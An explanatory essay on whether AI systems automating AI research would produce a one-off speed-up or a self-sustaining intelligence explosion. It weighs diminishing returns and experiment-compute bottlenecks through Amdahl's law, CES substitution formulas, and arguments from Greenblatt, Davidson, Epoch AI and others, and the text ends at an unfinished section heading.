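# Diminishing returns in optimisation, and how far smarter AI can speed up research limited by experiments

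## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI companies already use AI systems for much of their own research, and the leading ones aim to automate the rest. Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI would then improve. Some expect smarter, faster researchers to bring a matching increase in progress. Others expect much less, because improvements get harder to find as a system gets better, and because researchers have to test a new idea to know whether it works, which takes computing power that extra intelligence does not supply.

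If a laboratory's researchers started thinking, coding and reading results ten times as fast but had no extra computing power for experiments, progress would probably speed up by less than ten times, because many of their new ideas would have to wait for chips. It would probably still speed up somewhat, because they could drop bad ideas sooner and get more out of each run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, contains a rule of thumb for estimating the speedup: the pace of progress in algorithms is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, times compute to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the pace. Greenblatt credits about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs. The faster researchers don't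 affect the size of the training runs, so AI as a whole improves about 2.7 times as fast.

Greenblatt acknowledges that these exponents are guesses. He also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values the same tenfold gain speeds AI up by factors of 1.7 and 3.7 respectively.

### Three claims

People who doubt that smarter AI will speed up research very much tend to rely on three claims:

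- Gains get harder to find as a system improves.
- Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use up something scarce.
- More intelligence therefore speeds up research by much less than the gain in intelligence.

The "therefore" makes this look like a single argument, but each claim can be true without the others.

Returns can fall even when ideas are easy to test. For example, an engineer can time a new kernel, a small program that carries out the basic arithmetic of AI training on a chip, quickly and at little expense. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if the present kernel already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum performance, a better one can at most double it. Returns can also fall when no such limit is in sight, because people take the easy ideas first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if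 automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

Suppose each experiment in a field takes three months and yields as much knowledge as the last. Returns in that field don't diminish, but the pace of its experiments still limits its progress.

The conclusion about speed can be false even if both premises are true, because a more intelligent researcher might choose experiments so well that one run replaces ten. The conclusion can also be true when both premises are false. Chan and colleagues list tasks that resist automation and processes that take a long time as separate obstacles. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at human speed, that work will hold up the research however cheap the laboratory's tests are.

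A shortage of tests limits how large the speed-up is when the faster researchers arrive, while falling returns mostly limit how long it lasts. Greenblatt's rule deliberately leaves out falling returns, so the figure of 3.5 describes the laboratory's pace at the start and is a poor guide to its pace two years later.

### One cycle of AI research

Much of the research at issue aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the computing needed halves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

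Gains like this are the optimists' main reply to the claim of falling returns. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the exchange. Sceptics point out that ten times the computing power tends to add only one more "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99%, then from 99% to 99.9%. Optimists answer that a laboratory can get more out of the same computing power, and they cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the gain at roughly fourfold a year with people doing the research. Both can be right, because sharply falling returns from adding computing power don't prove that returns fall as sharply for every other way of making progress.

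Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more per page if its training text were filtered more strictly. She reads old results, guesses at a cause and writes the code, which takes thought but almost no computing. She then trains two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The training requires computing, but she still has to design the comparison and judge whether any difference is real or due to luck.

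If the filter seems to help, she tries it on larger models, because a change that works on a small model may do nothing for a big one. These tests use far more computing but take little more thought. Finally, the filter goes into a full training run alongside other changes. Chan and colleagues report that such a run can take three months or more. Even then, it may be hard to tell what the filter contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model as one reason why good scores on research benchmarks may not carry over to real research.

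Experimental compute is the computing power used to test ideas. Training compute produces the final model, and inference compute runs models once they are trained. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. The 90% includes all training that did not feed directly into a public product, so it covers large runs as well as quick trials.

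When an AI system does the research, its thinking uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Forecasting models do not always separate these two uses of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs AI researchers, and its author warns that it therefore cannot show when a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion.

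Suppose a research cycle takes 30 days, of which the researcher spends ten thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If she thinks ten times as fast, the cycle takes 21 days, so she completes about 1.4 times as many cycles in the same time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is no use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

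Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case. If today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large gain in research labour could plausibly matter a great deal. This argument is limited because thinking can be essential without being the main limit on speed. In the invented cycle, making the researcher ten times slower stretches 30 days to 120, a fourfold slowdown, while making her ten times faster speeds up the cycle by a factor of only 1.4. However, the example assumes that she does nothing useful with the nine days she saves. She could spend them working out which experiment to run, and how much that helps is probably the largest open question in the debate.

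Another reply to the shortage of experiments is that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on this to argue that limited computing power would slow automated research without necessarily stopping it from accelerating. Whether the reply works depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed, modest quality, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments. But if they can only trust experiments that use a set fraction of the computing in the largest training runs, efficiency gains do not increase the number they can run on the same chips. Chan and colleagues treat this question as unresolved.

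### Three kinds of speed-up

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "uplift" or "speed-up" for different quantities. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work. Algorithmic speed-up is how many times faster algorithmic efficiency grows than it did before. Capability speed-up is how many times faster AI as a whole improves than it did before, counting both algorithms and training compute. If AI speeds up only the researchers, labour uplift will be the largest of the three and capability speed-up the smallest.

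A large rise in code output may produce a much smaller speed-up in AI capabilities. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that this amounts to a labour uplift of about 2.8 if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else they do. Greenblatt's exponents convert that uplift into an algorithmic speed-up of 1.8, and his split between algorithms and training runs reduces this to a capability speed-up of about 1.5. Even the 2.8 may be too high, since AI may write longer code for the same job, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

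The same confusion affects the thresholds people quote. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa calculates that doubling algorithmic progress takes a labour uplift of about 3.5, while Greenblatt, using the same exponents, calculates that doubling the growth of capability takes about 5.3. Greenblatt's figure is higher because a third of capability growth comes from training runs that faster researchers do not enlarge. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so Greenblatt's seems the better match. Anthropic thought a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Taken literally, with the fourfold gain its staff reported, that means an uplift of 40, and Greenblatt is very sceptical that so much would be necessary.

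Even labour uplift has several meanings. Greenblatt's version asks how much faster employees would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. A second version asks how many more employees the company would need. That number would be higher, because ten people have to divide up a problem and so get less done than one person working ten times as fast. A third asks how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. This tends to overstate the benefit, since people with a fast assistant take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a tool to draw a project's task dependencies, one of Kwa's examples from METR. Using the first definition, Greenblatt guessed that labour uplift in April 2026 was about 1.55, compared with the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey. The gap between staff reports and other measures can be wider still. METR's later study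 of Anthropic found that staff reported about twelve times their unassisted productivity while capability scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### One-off and self-sustaining acceleration

The laboratory with ten times as many researchers gets a one-off speed-up. Its research becomes faster, but diminishing returns will gradually slow it again unless something keeps adding to the research effort. A self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or computing hardware, because each improved AI system does better research than the last.

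The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for the second outcome in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues quote this sentence to dispute it. The explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of an input it needs. Good's premise is only that each machine can design a better one. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, even though every machine designs a better one.

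Whether acceleration sustains itself therefore depends on how much each doubling of research effort improves efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Progress then speeds up if doubling total research effort brings more than one doubling of efficiency, and slows if it brings less. So automating all of AI research is not enough on its own to start an explosion. The size of the first speed-up does not determine whether acceleration lasts either, because a laboratory could jump to three times its old pace and then slow down, or start with a small gain that keeps growing.

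People also mean different things by an "explosion". Cunningham and colleagues use the word only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress made in months or less. Someone who thinks the first is impossible could still worry about the second.

Acceleration can also start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's computing to a tenth reduces the total to 55% of what it was. Cutting it to zero reduces the total to 50%, and progress then stops until a person or an AI system finds a way to improve the other process.

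## Why improvements get harder to find near an optimum

Economists often model research as a series of random draws. A researcher draws an idea, tests it, and keeps it only if it beats the best one so far. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a theory of industrial research this way. Researchers sample production techniques from a probability distribution, and the best techniques from past research form the frontier that a new one has to beat.

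Progress slows even in this simple setup. If the distribution never changes, each of the first ten ideas is equally likely to be the best of the ten, so the tenth idea has a one in ten chance of setting a record, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. These odds are the same for any distribution in which ties are impossible, but the distribution determines how much each new record adds.

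### Ceilings and tails

Suppose each idea tried is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. After n trials, the best score falls short of the maximum by 1/(n+1) on average. The average gap is 0.1 after 9 trials, 0.05 after 19 and 0.025 after 39. Each halving of the gap takes about as many new trials as all the earlier ones combined, and raises the best score by half as much as the previous halving.

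If scores instead have no ceiling, but each extra point makes ideas that score at least that high about 2.7 times rarer, the best result of n trials grows like the natural logarithm of n. A new record beats the old one by one point on average, however high the old one was, but each extra point multiplies the total number of trials needed by about 2.7.

A Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail. The share of ideas scoring above x falls as x^(−θ), so if θ is 2, ideas that are twice as good are four times as rare, whether the starting score is 10 or 10,000. The best result from n trials grows like n^(1/θ). If θ is 2, a hundred times as many trials make the best result ten times as good, and if θ is 1, the best result grows in proportion to the number of trials.

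| Total trials | Gap left below a hard ceiling | Best result with an exponential tail | Best result with a Pareto tail, θ = 2 (relative size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.8 | 100 |

Kortum used historical facts to choose between distributions. Research effort had grown exponentially, the number of patents had stayed flat, and productivity had kept rising. If total trials grow by a steady percentage, records arrive at a steady rate, which fits the flat number of patents. An exponential tail would then raise productivity by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. A Pareto tail fits continued growth. With a Pareto tail, productivity growth in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* is proportional to growth in the total stock of research.

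The choice between a Pareto and an exponential tail also depends on units, because the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed quantity has an exponential tail. If a benchmark score rises with the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the same discoveries will have a Pareto tail when measured in compute saved and an exponential tail when measured in benchmark points.

### Adjusting something that already works

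Most research modifies an existing design, whereas every idea in the lottery is a new one. The geometric model of evolution by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher fits this kind of research better. In the model, as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains, an organism is a point in a space of independent traits. One point is the optimum, and an organism's fitness depends on its distance from that point. A mutation can shift every trait at once. Fisher compared mutation to turning all of a microscope's many knobs at random, which has little chance of sharpening the image.

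If an organism has m traits and is at distance d from the optimum, the probability that a random change of size s helps is roughly 1 − Φ(s√m/2d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits, a distance of 1 and changes of size 0.2, the expression in brackets equals 1 and a change helps 16% of the time. When the organism halves its distance to the optimum, the expression equals 2 and a change of the same size helps only 2.3% of the time. After another halving, the formula gives a probability of about one in 30,000.

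Smaller changes are more likely to help, and the tiniest ones help almost half the time. If the searcher halves the size of its changes whenever the distance to the optimum halves, the chance of success stays at 16%, and each halving takes about the same number of trials. Drawing fresh designs under a ceiling takes far more trials, because each halving doubles the total number needed. Even with smaller changes, each halving brings only half the absolute gain of the one before.

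*Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes a laboratory test of Fisher's prediction. The experimenters evolved six strains of bacteria whose protein-building machinery started with defects of differing severity. Three of the strains gained an average of between 0.8 and 2.0 mutations in that machinery per population, and the other three gained none. Strains that were fitter at the start gained fewer of these mutations (correlation −0.993). This pattern fits what Fisher's model predicts, though six strains is a small sample and the fitter strains may have had bigger improvements available elsewhere in the cell.

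### Bacteria that keep improving

A slowdown in improvement does not show that a limit is close. The best evidence comes from Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, which began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium with a small amount of glucose, so the bacteria adapt to the same conditions for tens of thousands of generations. To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and compare growth rates.

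In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Both slow down, but the hyperbolic curve levels off at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness, while the power law rises without limit. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested the curves on later generations, using more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. The hyperbolic curve predicted that fitness would rise by 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. Fitness actually rose by 5.1%, and all nine populations improved.

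Bacteria can almost stop improving for practical purposes while still far from any detectable limit on fitness. On the fitted power law, fitness rose by about 46% in the first 10,000 generations, but by only 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Because the exponent is only 0.095, doubling fitness again would take roughly 1,500 times as many generations.

The curve fits alone are weaker evidence than the predictions. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) refitted the original data and found that the power law explained 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbolic curve 68.2%. There could also be a ceiling well above 1.7 that no one has detected yet.

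It is also hard to tell from the shape of the curve why gains slow. In Wiser and colleagues' model, a helpful mutation adds less to a bacterium that is already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between rival explanations, including ones in which mutations do not affect each other at all. Inferring a mechanism or a limit from a flattening curve of AI progress is difficult for the same reason.

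### From random search to a growth equation

The Pareto lottery leads directly to the equation that most economic models of AI research use. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, n the total number of trials so far, and R the number of new trials per year. If A = n^(1/θ), then differentiating with respect to time and replacing n by A^θ gives

dA/dt = (1/θ) · R · A^(1−θ).

The general version drops the constant and allows for duplicated work:

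dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β).

R now stands for research effort of any kind. λ measures how much the pace rises when more people work at once, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues take this equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation.

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. In the lottery, λ is 1 and β is θ, so r = 1/θ, and doubling total trials multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/θ). Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is also the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 0.5 and a field's research effort grows by 20% a year, its efficiency grows by about 10% a year.

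With a fixed research staff, the growth rate of A rises over time only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. But if AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, r is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. If r is 2 instead, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after about 41 months. No real technology would do that, so the equation must fail before then. The equation also leaves out experimental compute, and holding that compute fixed makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet.

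Only a Pareto tail gives a constant r. With an exponential tail, r falls as the search goes on. Doubling the number of trials from 1,000 to 2,000, for example, raises the best result from about 7.5 to 8.2, a gain of 9%. Under a hard ceiling, r goes to zero. So a measured r above 1 shows that returns are high enough for acceleration now, but they may not stay that high over the next few doublings.

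### What a more intelligent researcher changes

If a smarter researcher's ideas are ten times as likely to exceed any given level of performance, each of her trials is worth ten ordinary ones.

Suppose results in a field have an exponential tail, and the field has run 1,000 trials and adds 100 a year. At the ordinary hit rate, the next year's work would raise the best result by about 0.095 points. If a researcher makes the hit rate ten times higher, that year's work is worth 1,000 ordinary trials. This doubles the effective total and raises the best result by 0.69 points, about seven times as much. The following year takes the effective total from 2,000 to 3,000 and adds 0.41 points. The tenth year takes it from 10,000 to 11,000 and adds only 0.095. That is still almost twice what the field would have gained that year without her, because ordinary research would have slowed too. To sustain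 the first year's gain, her hit rate would have to keep rising.

When there is a hard ceiling, the same tenfold advantage leaves about a tenth of the gap that would otherwise remain after the same number of trials. That could matter a lot if the gap is large, but hardly at all if a field has already closed 99% of it.

This assumes her advantage is the same at every level of difficulty, which may be wrong. She may be ten times as likely to have a good idea and a thousand times as likely to have a great one. Intelligence would then change the shape of the tail, and the effect would last. Cutting θ from 2 to 1, for example, would raise r from 0.5 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim to know how AI capability, human labour and experimental compute combine to produce progress. They say that this depends on the returns to intelligence and on how people and AI systems differ, and that researchers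 understand both poorly.

### Researchers don't search at random

One objection to all these models is that engineers don't choose changes at random. In Fisher's model, a researcher who knew the direction of the optimum would improve the design with any step that way shorter than twice the remaining distance, however many traits there were. Real researchers have partial knowledge of the direction, from theory and earlier results.

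Evolution cannot plan or predict which changes will help. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives the example of a nerve in giraffes that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it started. An engineer would have rerouted it. The evolution of bacteria is therefore probably a poor guide to how quickly people or AI systems can approach a limit. But knowing which changes will help doesn't raise the limit, and a kernel running at half of its chip's maximum performance can still at most double its performance.

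A more serious objection is that a new design can change which improvements are available to find. The medium in Lenski's experiment has always contained citrate, which the ancestral bacteria could not eat. After many thousands of generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to grow on it. Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their comparison, partly because the standard fitness test no longer works on it. The slow power law therefore describes only populations that never evolved this ability.

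AI research has had similar openings. Fine-tuning models after their main training, or giving them tools and more time to reason, allowed improvements that no refinement of the main training run would have revealed. If researchers keep finding new approaches as old ones run out, a field can improve steadily even though each approach has a limit.

But new approaches may also get harder to find. Only one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to use citrate. Forethought also points out that growing hardware may have given AI researchers easy ideas to find, because some algorithms only work at larger scales and nobody had looked for them before. An AI system working on a fixed stock of chips would not have this advantage, so Forethought cuts its estimate of r by nearly half.

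### How far AI software may be from its limits

Falling returns matter much less if the ceiling is very far away. Forethought tries to estimate the distance from the first AI that could fully automate AI research. It assumes that training this AI takes 10^28 computing operations. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 over a lifetime of learning, so the AI would need about 10,000 times as much computing as a person to reach the same level. Both figures are uncertain, so Forethought gives a range of 100 to 1 million times.

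Human learning is not the limit either. Forethought lists ways in which a learning system could beat it and guesses at the gain from each:

| Possible advantage over human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the learning on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
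| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between four and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top figure to ten, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to six to 16 orders of magnitude. At the recent pace of about a factor of ten a year from algorithms and hardware combined, that is six to 16 years of progress.

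Forethought admits that this is guesswork. The largest entry in the table comes from applying a rule for language models, which recommends about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter, to the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses, and nobody knows whether brains follow that rule. The total is also far larger than any gain on record, including the 700-fold gain since 2019, which is a little under three orders of magnitude. The beyond-human part of the estimate concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same computing, which may differ from how much less computing developers could use to reproduce a given capability.

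Still, the ceiling would be an immediate obstacle only if the estimate were wrong by a very large factor. How r changes on the way there matters more. Forethought assumes that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. Its median starting value for r is 1.2, and its middle estimate of the distance to the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude. With those values, r drops below 1 after about 1.8 orders of magnitude (a 70-fold gain), only a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Progress would continue, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought says that assuming a straight-line decline in r could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed high until close to the ceiling, acceleration could last several times as long.

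### Whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns

Perhaps AI systems cannot become much better thinkers than people, however efficient their software. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay and returned to the subject in March 2026, in posts quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because a ball that is already nearly a perfect sphere can't get much rounder. He accepts that smart people are a little short of the bound and that machines have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can already get most of those benefits from external tools.

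Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, suggest why such a bound might exist. Many outcomes depend partly on chance, which nobody can predict. They think trained people already perform close to this limit in most fields outside games like chess. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, took the opposite view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). According to Forethought, he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and concluded that there would be an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

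Evolution is ambiguous evidence. If human intelligence stopped rising because more of it brought little benefit, that would support Chollet. But the brain uses 15–20% of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Either limit could have stopped brains from growing long before more intelligence stopped being useful, and neither applies to a data centre.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Raising a reasoner's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, and raising it again to 99.99% adds only 0.09. Yet each improvement makes projects about ten times as long possible. If the total risk of error must stay below 10%, the reasoner can take about ten steps in a row at 99%, about 100 at 99.9% and about 1,000 at 99.99%. This works only if the errors come from the reasoner. If chance decides 1% of the outcomes, accuracy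 stays at 99% and the limit stays at about ten steps.

Smith takes Chollet's hypothesis seriously but doubts that it limits progress much. Companies can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centres, and the copies add research effort even if none is cleverer than the best person. He also suspects that some regularities in nature are too complicated for any person to grasp or explain, yet orderly enough for an AI to exploit. If so, a team of people with ordinary computers could not match the AI.

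AI research seems less subject to chance than elections, because a laboratory with spare computing power can repeat an experiment that gave an unclear result or run it on a larger model.

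## How far more thinking can replace experiments in theory

If half the work on a project takes a fixed amount of time, the project can get at most twice as fast, even if the other half takes no time at all. This is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k).

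If a researcher spends ten days of her 30-day cycle thinking, then f, the share of the cycle spent on thinking, is one third. Even instant thinking would speed up the cycle by a factor of only 1.5.

The law also applies to tasks that AI can't yet do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses it to calculate how far automation multiplies research labour. If AI does 90% of the tasks far faster than people could, people can spend all their time on the other 10%, so they get ten times as much done. At 99% the factor is 100. METR considers this conservative because it assumes that extra work on the automated tasks never makes up for the tasks left to people.

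Amdahl's law may not describe experiments as well, because it assumes that thinking and experiments alternate. If a laboratory already has more good ideas than it can test, and its chips run day and night, faster thinking adds to the queue of ideas without speeding up progress. But researchers might also use the extra thinking to work out from old results what a new run would show. They could then skip some experiments, and the gain could go well beyond Amdahl's limit.

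### A formula for partial substitution

Economists cover this whole range with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. If experimental compute stays fixed, the formula is

S = (α·u^ρ + 1 − α)^(1/ρ).

S is the algorithmic speed-up, u is the labour uplift and α is the weight of labour. At the starting point, where u is 1, adding 1% more labour raises the pace of progress by α%. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other.

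As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the formula becomes S = u^α. This is the Cobb–Douglas case, and Greenblatt's rule is an example with an exponent of 0.55. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula is Amdahl's law with f equal to α. When σ is 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportion, so more labour alone achieves nothing.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so u^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The speed-up therefore cannot exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ), however much labour the laboratory adds. The table shows the speed-up when α is 0.5.

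| σ | ρ | Labour uplift of 10 | Labour uplift of 100 | Labour uplift of 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportion) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of σ matters a lot at an uplift of 1,000 but very little at the uplifts laboratories have probably had so far. At Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for April 2026, the Cobb–Douglas case gives a speed-up of 1.24 and a ρ of −0.4 gives 1.23. These are too close to distinguish with any realistic measurement, so a laboratory could approach a low ceiling without seeing much sign of it.

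The ceiling also depends heavily on α. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 2.8 when α is one third, 5.7 when α is 0.5, and 20 when α is 0.7.

### The objection from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Barnett, is the best-known use of this formula to argue against an intelligence explosion. They accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, AI software might have roughly even odds of improving itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. But they think research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they have looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. They admit that this pattern can't show how hard it is to replace experiments with research effort.

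Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they use one from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. According to Epoch AI, a σ this low would end any software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research without setting off an explosion. This is weak evidence about experiments, because if those tools automated 30% of researchers' work, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of 1.4 even in a field that needed no experiments. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that this history is little direct evidence about thinking versus experiments, and that all their evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of 1 or more. They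 conclude that people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* takes a similar view, and adds real-world data as another likely bottleneck.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, responds to the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), first by converting it into a limit on speed. A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI software progress to about six times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about two and about 100 times today's pace.

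Several of Davidson's replies question whether a figure from manufacturing applies at all. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise the ratio of labour to compute by many factors of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over that range. The data also cover only the effect of hiring more workers, not of making them cleverer or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times as fast.

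Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson takes an explanation from Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation for research. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has too few machines for them, but given time it can find ways of working that need fewer machines per worker. Over decades, the economy behaves roughly as if σ were 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, so the long-run figure would apply. But if the laboratory has to run experiments to find out which new ways of working are reliable, the shortage of compute would slow the reorganisation too.

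His other replies are about how laboratories could get more out of the compute they have:

- Smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from a model that needs a hundredth of the compute, the same chips can run a hundred times as many tests.
- Better choice of experiments. Suppose nine runs in ten fail, and a better researcher can spot the failures a tenth of the way through. Ten runs then use as much compute as 1.9 full runs, so she can try about five times as many ideas.
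- More efficient code. AI engineers could optimise every layer of the software that experiments run on. Davidson thinks this would bring much larger gains in AI than in a washing-machine factory.

Each of these has a limit. Early stopping can't save more compute than the failed runs would have used, and no code can run faster than its chip allows. Davidson's imaginary sceptic argues that once laboratories have optimised their experiments, ideas will keep getting harder to find, each will take more experiments, and progress on fixed compute will slow.

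He replies that there are many routes to better AI, and only one of them has to work. The formula treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link, but a laboratory that can't run large experiments could turn to better tools for existing models, or to training data produced by the models themselves. The objection holds only if compute limits every route. His reply is a fair argument that progress need not stop completely, but it is weaker as an argument about speed, because the routes that need the least compute may also have the least left to gain.

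Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a maximum speed-up below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases these judgements on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. He is therefore choosing ρ to fit his view of the maximum speed-up, although the formula was meant to predict it. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

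He also says that the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference in the early stages. That is true for a tenfold uplift, which gives a speed-up of 2.8 at one end of the range and 3.2 at the other. But a thousandfold uplift, which he counts as early, gives speed-ups of 10 and 32.

His final estimate is closer to Epoch AI's view than the argument suggests. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite limited compute, better software will within a year have the same effect as multiplying training compute by at least 100,000. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the overall conclusion.

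### Why a strict bottleneck should already have shown

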